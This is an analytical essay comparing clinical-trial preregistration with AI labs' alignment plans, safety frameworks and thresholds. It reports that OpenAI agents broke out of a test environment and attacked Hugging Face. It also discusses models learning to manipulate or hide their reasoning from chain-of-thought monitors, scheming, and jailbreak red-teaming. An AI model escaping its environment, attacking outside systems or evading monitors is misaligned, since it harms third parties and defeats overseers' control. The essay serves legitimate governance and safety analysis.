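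ICH warns that changing the estimand during a trial can make the trial less credible, and says teams should normally make such changes through a formal amendment. If something unforeseen happens to patients, the team should explain how its response affects both the calculation and the question the trial answers. The Oxford researchers followed the same principle in their own study, disclosing in the article that they had added two outcomes that were not in their protocol.

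### Vague entries, missing results and weak enforcement

If a registered outcome is vague, readers cannot tell whether it was later switched, because almost any result will fit it. *Annals* editors complained that registry entries are often vague or wrong, and Goldacre and colleagues partly support that complaint. For one trial, they found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. They suggest that an article should tell readers when the original outcomes were too imprecise to check.

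Registration can also come too late. US law lets teams register up to 21 days after the first patient enrolls, although many leading journals require registration before enrollment begins. A team can rarely learn much about a drug in three weeks, but one that registers years late may already know how its trial is going.

Many trial results never appear. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites figures showing that researchers have published 98 per cent of antidepressant trials with positive results but only 48 per cent of those with negative ones. US rules require many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers (FDA, 2026) about over 3,000 trials (Foley & Lardner, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026). Of the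 trials that the FDA thought were very likely to be covered by the rules, 29.6 per cent had no posted results. The FDA did not disclose what period it had examined (King & Spalding, *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results*, 2026), so this figure does not show whether reporting is getting better or worse.

The FDA can fine anyone who does not correct a violation within 30 days of a formal notice up to $10,000 a day. By July 2026, however, its *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed only eight notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. For thousands of other trials, the planned outcomes are public but the results are not.

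## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their alignment methods

AI developers tend to publish plenty of results but seldom say beforehand what they would count as success or failure. Drug companies that register a trial and never post its results have the opposite problem. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each described how they hope to align systems more capable than people, but they answer some of the seven questions much better than others.

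### OpenAI's Superalignment plan of 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by senior researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to align superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). OpenAI wrote that its existing methods relied on human supervision and would not work for such systems. It planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that research.

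| Question | OpenAI's answer in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| What do its authors claim? | They aim to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. |
| Under which conditions? | The AI is much smarter than people. They set no limits on its tasks or uses. |
| Against which hazards? | AI that escapes human control. Other teams handle misuse, bias and disinformation. |
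| By what method will they show it? | AI-assisted supervision, automated searches for bad behaviour, and tests on deliberately misaligned models. |
| What result counts as pass or fail? | Evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. |
| Who judges? | That community, with no named body to speak for it. |
| How may people change the statement? | OpenAI expects its priorities to "evolve substantially" and gives no procedure. |

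The tests on misaligned models came closest to an acceptance criterion. The team would train some models to misbehave and check whether its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. The team could count how many models it caught, for example 12 out of 20, but OpenAI did not say how many it had to catch. A fault that researchers plant may also be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training.

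OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. This was much less than 20 per cent of what it would buy later. OpenAI gave no total and no yearly schedule, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the pledge. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never got close to the promised amount.

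The four-year deadline falls in July 2027. OpenAI still intends to automate alignment research, but it now has a different timetable.

### The automated researcher in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes the company's progress towards an automated AI researcher, which it wants to have by March 2028. OpenAI expects this system to work on alignment as well as on making models more capable. The 2023 plan treated an automated alignment researcher as the first step towards solving the alignment problem by July 2027, eight months before OpenAI now aims to have a similar system.

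OpenAI also reported that it had met an earlier goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and no limit on human help, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as missing the goal. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

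The other figures mostly measure how much work the agents do. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human labour. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI warns that such numbers are easy to collect and hard to interpret. None of them measures whether an agent's alignment research is correct, and people may be unable to check this.

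The company admits it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to" aligned, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little human help. It promises to slow or stop work that poses an "unacceptable safety risk", but does not define the term.

### How OpenAI trains and checks its models

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the clearest account of the company's alignment methods. It describes two main ways to train a model to be aligned.

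The first method uses rewards. A model attempts a task, another AI usually judges whether its actions fit a written set of principles, and training reinforces the actions that do. Pachocki calls this very effective in the average case but brittle, because the model has to extend what it learned to situations training did not cover. His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke into systems outside their task.

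The second way relies on what the model learned from its original training text. Developers add examples of good conduct, or steer the model towards the better-behaved characters it has learned to imitate. This can fail when later training pushes the model to achieve very hard objectives, because the model can learn to distort its apparently aligned reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, so OpenAI has to check the results by experiment. Its main bet has been chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor reads it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there.

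Monitoring works best when the model has to write out its reasoning to do something dangerous, and when it cannot tailor that reasoning for the monitor. According to Pachocki, both conditions are weakening:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise some of those messages.
- They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
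- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

This comes close to describing an operating envelope, and few developers have been so open about a method they depend on. But Pachocki does not say how unreliable the monitor would have to become before OpenAI stopped counting it as evidence. He also believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, but he does not give a time limit.

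### Thresholds in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets triggers in advance. Its second version, from April 2025, tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. These thresholds measure what a model can do, not what it will try to do. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, a companion document for legal requirements, adds risk tiers for loss of control.

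The Critical level had its first real test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached it in cybersecurity. OpenAI moved work on the model into more secure environments. The threshold, written 16 months earlier, had led the company to restrict its own work, as an advance statement is supposed to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September.

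OpenAI had defined its response less fully than the trigger for it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, points out that OpenAI had not specified what it would do about Critical models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said that it had defined stronger security requirements in the weeks since the Hugging Face attack, had started to put them in place and would revise the framework. It had to decide which safeguards were enough while it was waiting to release a model that needed them.

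The self-improvement threshold is harder to apply. One way to reach Critical is for AI to speed up progress between model generations fivefold for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that this would come too late, since seven months at five times the normal speed is nearly three years' progress. It adds that OpenAI does not define "several months" or explain how to tell when two generations represent equal progress, and that no outside evaluator checked this category for GPT-5.5.

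It proposes a simpler rule, under which development would stop once an independent body found that an AI could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. That rule would be easier to check, although the choice of two months is also a judgement, and a test with enough tasks of that length would be expensive to build. OpenAI's threshold has another trigger, a superhuman research agent, which could come sooner but would be no easier to measure.

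### What OpenAI did when it paused

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause delayed its work and cost it money, so there is reason to take its promise to slow down seriously.

In the same August post, OpenAI described a new monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams if it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

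OpenAI applied no comparable rule to a larger decision, whether to start its biggest planned reinforcement learning run. As of 18 August, the run was on hold while the company gathered "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI did not say which tests the smaller models had to pass, or who outside the company would see the results before the run began. Tepco's executives were in a similar position when they asked for more research on tsunamis.

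Restricting one model also did little to slow OpenAI down overall. In the week after it tightened the rules for Astra, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59.2 per cent, according to OpenAI. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI volunteered these figures and sensibly concluded that any agreement on pacing has to consider where the freed computing power goes.

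### The November proposals

In November, OpenAI began proposing industry-wide limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), log-perplexity is −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next.

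Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know which ones. He also proposes, in the passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they reach a concrete monitoring milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. This proposal resembles a licence condition more than any other OpenAI statement does, because it would tie a measurable limit to something developers must achieve first. However, it lacks a number for the limit and a test for the milestone.

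The measure also needs work. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models assign a sentence the same probability, giving each a total of 12 on the logarithmic scale. If one splits the sentence into 15 tokens and the other into 20, their scores per token are 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove that difference, but companies would still have to agree on the test text.

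More fundamentally, perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after its initial training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki presents the measure as one input to shared standards, and his proposed limits would also use other measurements.

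OpenAI has made more definite progress on deciding who assesses its models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will independently assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The arrangement includes on-site work, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. Outside assessors can find problems that employees miss, but their verdict will mean more if OpenAI tells them beforehand what result would stop a release.

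Two weeks later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This was in addition to the goal OpenAI set itself in 2023 of aligning AI much smarter than humans.

### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Google DeepMind's main account of its alignment methods is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues published in April 2025. The paper considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems that are as good as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It presents an approach to research and does not claim to be a solution.

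The paper is unusually clear about hazards. It lists four: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks, which arise when many people and systems interact and no single one is at fault. It proposes technical measures only for the first two, so a reader can see what the plan leaves out, as with floods in the bridge example.

It also lists five assumptions. The right-hand column below is not from the paper. It gives observations that would count against each one.

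| Assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using today's basic approach, improving AI with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. | A leading system that works on quite different principles |
| AI abilities will not stop at the human level. | Progress that levels off near human ability despite more investment |
| The timing is uncertain, and very capable AI could arrive by 2030. | Very little, since it allows for early or late arrival |
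| AI could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed it up further. | AI that does most of the research without making progress any faster |
| Abilities will not jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow gradually. | A small increase in either that brings a large jump in ability |

The plan depends most on the last assumption, that abilities grow gradually. If they do, developers can test a safety method on today's models, find its faults and repair it before the next models make those faults dangerous. They can also leave the problems of far more capable systems until later. If abilities jumped between two tests, the results from the weaker model could be useless as evidence about the stronger one.

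The assumption is testable in principle, but someone has to specify how large a jump would refute it. Smooth progress on one measure isn't enough to confirm it. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, responded to OpenAI's perplexity figures by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

### Amplified oversight and the Frontier Safety Framework

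Google DeepMind's first defence against misalignment is amplified oversight, its term for scalable oversight. It is meant to let people with AI assistance judge an answer about as well as they could if they understood all the system's reasons for giving it.

One technique is debate. Suppose an AI proposes a change to a large program and says the change is safe. A second AI argues that it opens a security hole and points to the line responsible. The first replies, and a person decides which is right. The person has to read only the disputed lines, not the whole program. Debate helps if a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. It fails if a dishonest debater can spread an error over so many plausible steps that the honest one cannot point to it, or if both systems miss the same hole.

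The second defence is meant for the possibility that the first may fail. Developers would treat the model like an employee they do not trust, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. The paper describes both defences in some detail, but it does not specify a result that would show amplified oversight had failed, such as a minimum accuracy for human judges on problems with known answers.

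Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to setting triggers. Its second version, from February 2025, included an exploratory section on models that might deceive their developers. At the first level, a model understands its situation and avoids basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it could undermine human control. The proposed response is to monitor the model's written reasoning automatically. At the next level, the model could undermine control without such a monitor catching it, and the framework describes further safeguards for this level as still a subject of research.

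Google DeepMind's published response therefore doesn't cover what the company would do once chain-of-thought monitoring stops working, and Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring is already declining. Google DeepMind has separately drafted a safety case on scheming, where an AI hides its real goals from its developers. The framework's third version, from September 2025, extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that can greatly speed up AI research. Google DeepMind's own governance bodies judge the results, and the company can rewrite the framework, as it did when it dropped its early commitment to put development on hold.

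### Can AI be trusted to solve alignment?

In its 2023 and 2026 plans, OpenAI expects AI to do much of the alignment research. Critics object that this identifies who will develop the alignment methods without describing the methods. An aircraft maker could not get a certification plan approved by promising that a brilliant engineer it had not yet hired would work out how to show that the wings will hold, because the FAA would have no means of compliance to assess.

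The plan also needs three things to happen in order. AI has to become useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous. Its owner then has to use it for that research, even though the same system could help build a more capable model and beat a competitor to market. Finally, people have to recognise which of its proposals are sound. Otherwise, a misaligned AI could propose a convincing method that leaves its successor misaligned too. OpenAI discusses all of these difficulties in its documents but gives no test for any of them.

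Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds a related circularity in Pachocki's essay. Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI, which makes more powerful AI the answer to dangerous AI. The argument isn't strictly circular, since a model can be good enough to repair software and still be too weak to take over a company. But it works only if the defenders' models are aligned, which the plan has yet to show.

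Defenders of the plan can reply that research differs from construction because nobody can specify a discovery before making it, and that a fixed plan would soon be a bad one. OpenAI takes this view in *How we think about safety and alignment*, saying that it cannot predict every alignment problem from theory and has to learn from using its systems in the world. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change.

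OpenAI's history supports this reply. The Superalignment announcement did not mention chain-of-thought monitoring, which later became the company's main way of checking its models. If the team had been held strictly to its 2023 list of methods, it might have neglected the most useful tool of the next three years. Automating research may also be a smaller step than critics suggest, because people can check some of the work as it comes in and give the system harder problems only after it does well on easier ones.

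The reply justifies changing the method but is a weaker reason for having no test. Clinical researchers can amend a protocol, but they still name the primary outcome before they see the data. OpenAI could likewise keep its research programme open to change but state publicly, before its largest training run, what the smaller models must do to justify that run.

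## Anthropic's alignment goal, published in February 2026 and retired in October

Anthropic went further than OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026 by setting a public alignment goal with a deadline. It was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document in which Anthropic explains how it wants its Claude models to behave. The deadline was 1 October. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October without saying whether it had met it.

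The goal was part of the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of improvements that Anthropic plans to make in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic (2026) hopes that public targets will act as a "forcing function" on work that needs many departments to cooperate. When Anthropic completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old text to an archive.

### The goal as set on 19 February

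The February text, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), had two parts. Under one, Anthropic would update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. It would also check for egregious conflicts between the constitution and a representative sample of the data and rewards from post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour. It was moderately confident that it could do this.

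The other part concerned alignment assessments, in which Anthropic looks for harmful tendencies in a model. Anthropic wanted interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to reveal things that tests of behaviour alone would miss. It also planned to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that a model is aligned, which means trying hard to prove them wrong. It would probably do this by checking whether its assessments could catch models deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic had moderate confidence in the interpretability work and high confidence in the rest. It admitted that its red-teaming so far had been too limited to count as thorough.

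Anthropic would assess any model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report before releasing it to the public. For riskier models used only inside the company, it allowed itself "a reasonable period" after deployment to do the assessment.

This answers several of the seven questions from the bridge test. The method is fairly clear, and the conditions are stated unusually openly, since the data checks covered only Anthropic's main models and only conflicts that Claude could detect. The second limit matters a great deal because, if training had given Claude a mistaken idea of honesty, Claude might overlook data that taught the same mistake.

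The goal's weakest answer was on what would count as pass or fail. Most of the goal consisted of activities, such as running a process or maintaining a set of tests. If an assessment had found alarming behaviour in a model, the goal would still have counted as met because Anthropic had done the assessment. The one result Anthropic described was a long-term aim that released models should rarely violate the constitution egregiously in real use unless a user tricks them into it. That aim could have been an acceptance criterion if it had included a number, such as fewer than one conversation in a million.

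### The July rewording

On 10 July, 12 weeks before the deadline, Anthropic changed the rule about updating the constitution. The 90-day period, which began at an internal update under the February text, would now begin when Anthropic deployed a model trained on the updated constitution, internally or externally.

Suppose Anthropic had revised the constitution on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 June. The public version would have been due by 30 May under the February wording, before anyone was using the model, and by 30 August under the July wording.

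Anthropic called the change a clarification. A deployment is a more definite event than an internal update, so the new deadline is easier to apply. It also gives Anthropic more time, and it sets no deadline for a version that never reaches a deployed model. The archive contains both texts, so readers can judge the change themselves.

### What Anthropic reported in October

The October update covers each part of the goal. It refers to system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about new models and their test results.

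| What Anthropic planned | Stated confidence | What it reported on 19 October |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Moderate | It had done so. |
| Check a sample of training data and rewards | Moderate | It ran the checks at first, then stopped doing them routinely. |
| Assess models' alignment | High | It reports how well every assessed model follows the constitution. |
| Learn more from interpretability than from behaviour alone | Moderate | All recent system cards include evidence from interpretability. |
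| Thoroughly red-team the alignment arguments | High, apart from any interpretability work | It did this, but less extensively than it had intended. |

Anthropic admits only one shortfall, in red-teaming, where it had mostly been confident, and it does not explain what went wrong. The update shows that Anthropic uses interpretability methods, but not whether they revealed anything that behavioural tests had missed.

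Anthropic said it dropped the routine data checks because they had found nothing "beyond what our existing review processes were already catching". A later repeat on another sample also flagged nothing. Dropping a redundant check is reasonable, but finding nothing is weak evidence unless readers know how many items Anthropic checked and how good the process was at spotting conflicts. If a perfect check of 3,000 random items finds no conflicts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. If the check misses half of all conflicts, the rate could be as high as about 1 in 500.

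Anthropic published neither figure in its update. It could have estimated how many conflicts the process misses by planting bad examples and counting how many the process found. Anthropic also had not said in February what result would justify stopping the checks, so it based the decision on a standard chosen after seeing the results.

Anthropic retired the whole goal because it wanted to spend more time "reflecting on which goals are most effective for alignment". In its policy, Anthropic promises to try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Since the update does not explain the shortfall in red-teaming, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic kept that promise here.

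### What remains on the roadmap

The 19 October roadmap has five goals with target dates, none of them in the alignment section. That section contains only a minimum plan to keep updating the public constitution within 90 days, on the July terms. Anthropic also says it will publish more of its thinking about alignment goals, but gives no date.

Anthropic still has a deadline for some related work. By 1 January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by its own models. One stated purpose is to make sure models follow the constitution.

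The roadmap also still depends on the retired goal. Anthropic thinks AI systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Elsewhere in the roadmap, it says it expects to be "consistently implementing systematic alignment audits" by then.

That point may be close. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, three weeks after retiring the goal, Anthropic told investors it had met its policy's threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. The plan for that threshold includes systematic alignment assessments, so Anthropic still intends to do them, but it has no dated public goal by which anyone could tell whether it is doing enough.

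### The red-teaming goal completed in the same update

Anthropic had more success with a goal about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. It pays outsiders to report them through a bug bounty programme. In February 2026, it set out to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. It aimed to finish by 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026.

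It built an automated system and compared its results with the best human submissions. The comparison covered eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

Anthropic had published part of this test in advance:

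| Detail of the test | Published in February | Published with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the system had to match | All bounty participants together | The best human submission in each comparison |
| Safeguards | Classifiers for chemical and biological weapons | Three generations of classifiers for biological weapons |
| Tasks | Not stated | Eight bounty questions |
| Human results used | Not stated | Bounties run from 20 April to 11 September 2026 |
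| Pass mark | Internal findings more substantial "in aggregate" | Matched or won 24 of 24 |
| How to score a jailbreak | Not stated | Not stated |
| Judge | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Luck does not plausibly explain the result. If the system and the best human were evenly matched, the system would win all 23 untied comparisons about once in 8 million attempts. The comparisons were not independent, because the same eight questions came up three times. But even eight wins out of eight would happen only once in 256 attempts.

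Because Anthropic published some details late, readers cannot tell whether it decided them before it ran the test. It does not say whether it used all the questions from its bounties, or why the comparison covered only biological weapons. The phrase "in aggregate" is also ambiguous. Hundreds of people may find many different jailbreaks, each less effective than the system's best one, and Anthropic has to block them all. Comparing only the best submissions would not reveal this. Anthropic plans a longer post about the work, and it may well have settled these points internally before the test. Publishing them in April, when the bounties began, would have let readers confirm that.

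Even so, this was a much better test than anything in the alignment goal, because Anthropic had committed to a comparison that could come out against it. The comparison was possible because other people were already looking for jailbreaks, which gave Anthropic something to compare with. Nobody has a similar list of the bad tendencies in a real model. The closest equivalent is the exercise with deliberately misaligned models, and Anthropic could have stated in February how many of those models its assessments had to catch.

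### From required safeguards to strong arguments

Anthropic published the roadmap with a rewrite of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since September 2023, the policy had linked dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they would require. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless measures kept the risk acceptable.

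Anthropic had already begun to specify less in advance. Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the policy's changelog, fixed tests could miss new risks, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also disclosed some minor breaches of the first version, such as finishing one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the testing interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below.

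If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. It conceded that it was getting difficult to rule out that the model had reached it, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

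Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement to write the case. Southern Nuclear had to apply publicly to the NRC to change its wall limit at Vogtle, but Anthropic needed only its own board's approval for these changes.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or on which safeguards it will then need. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. Anthropic commits to this for its most capable models only under certain conditions:

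- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If neither condition holds, Anthropic does not have to delay, though it says it would strongly consider a pause. This gap includes the obvious case where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

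The policy's definition of automated research has also changed repeatedly. Version 3.0 set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April, version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4, from July, requires progress at twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

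Version 3.4 was probably still in force in mid-November, when the latest entry on Anthropic's policy page was a risk report from August, according to Zinner. Anthropic's board must approve any new version, and the company must publish it by the date it takes effect. The roadmap's goals are easier to change because the policy does not require board approval. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress openly.

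### The dispute over version 3

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He objects that Anthropic promises a strong argument but judges its strength itself, and that a company can always convince itself if the stakes are high enough. He accepts that nobody yet knows where all the limits should be, but thinks it is a bad sign if a developer cannot name any. He also argues that the plans for automated research would help against misuse and theft, but would do little about AI that rapidly becomes more capable than the people supervising it.

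Williams and Freund of GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, were less hostile. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they worry that without the old commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They object that Anthropic both sets the roadmap's goals and judges the results, so it is "grading its own homework". They suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or spending for those goals.

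On balance, though, they came to think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to make a commitment it won't keep. They point out that the old policy was never as strict as many people believed. A footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it in detail. His first argument is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky makes a similar argument for risk reports, as Mowshowitz describes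 it. If a report can't block a release, the people writing it have less reason to play down what they find.

Events in November give this argument some support. Anthropic used forecasts to declare the threshold for automated research met before any released model had reached it. It might have waited longer if the declaration had forced it to stop work. Even so, the declaration may have been late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

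The bad incentive exists because the company that would lose out from a pause also decides whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic responded by reducing the consequences of crossing the threshold. Regulators of reactors and aircraft respond by having someone else make the decision, although Boeing's 737 MAX shows that this can also fail. Anthropic favours outside judges in principle, and says in the policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are good enough.

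Anthropic can also still hold a model back when no rule requires it. In late November, it delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. That condition doesn't specify what progress would satisfy the company.

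### How the record compares with a trial registry

The roadmap's archive compares well with ClinicalTrials.gov as a record of changes. Anthropic dates each version of a goal, keeps the earlier wording and usually gives a reason for the change. It also logged the correction of a mistyped deadline. In May, it moved the deadline for one stage of a security project from 15 May to 30 September and explained that other security work was more urgent. In October, it reported that it had not focused on the physical security measures it had planned for the project.

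Anthropic also volunteered that its red-teaming of alignment arguments had fallen short, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. Most of the trial articles the Oxford team checked left some deviations unreported. OpenAI's Superalignment team ended without a comparable public account of which parts of its plan it had completed.

But a registry is run by someone other than the people whose plans it records, whereas Anthropic controls its own archive. It removes some details from the public roadmap for security and commercial reasons, although its full-time employees and board see the complete version. Anthropic also decides what counts as success. It considers four of the five goals in the archive completed, all except the alignment goal. One of the four is the security project, which it says it "broadly achieved".

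Outsiders may soon be better able to check whether Anthropic meets its goals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access similar to an employee's. If Anthropic asked them to grade its roadmap goals and let them see each test before it began, that would answer much of the complaint that the company grades itself.

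Drug companies can abandon registered trials, just as Anthropic could retire its goal. The registry entry stays online, but the company cannot use the abandoned trial to get the drug approved. None of Anthropic's releases depended on meeting the alignment goal. Anthropic published the system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, three weeks after retiring the goal.

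## Safety cases and risk reports for misalignment

Under its current policy, Anthropic relies more on strong arguments that its models are safe than on tests fixed in advance. Engineers have a standard form for such arguments, called the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and sketches one for an imaginary AI system.

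| Part | What it contains | Example from the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The level of safety the developer says it has reached | The chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million a year. |
| Argument | Why the evidence is enough to support the claim | The system lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event. |
| Evidence | Test results, expert opinion and other support | Tests of dangerous abilities, and a report by outsiders who tried to make the system misbehave |
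| Context | The conditions under which the argument holds | Anyone with a free account can use the system. The developer must write a new case once the system improves beyond a stated margin. |

Good test results make a safety case only if someone explains why they mean the system is safe enough. Beam theory made this connection for the bridge, but AI developers have no equivalent theory, and experience cannot replace one. To support the claim in the table from experience alone, at 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

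A design basis leaves the applicant less choice than a safety case does, because the regulator specifies most of the accidents to analyze and the limits to meet. Whoever writes a safety case chooses the argument, the evidence and often the dangers to consider. Buhl and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, because very specific commitments may not suit future AI systems that nobody understands yet. But a developer who chooses the argument after seeing the test results can pick one that the results happen to support.

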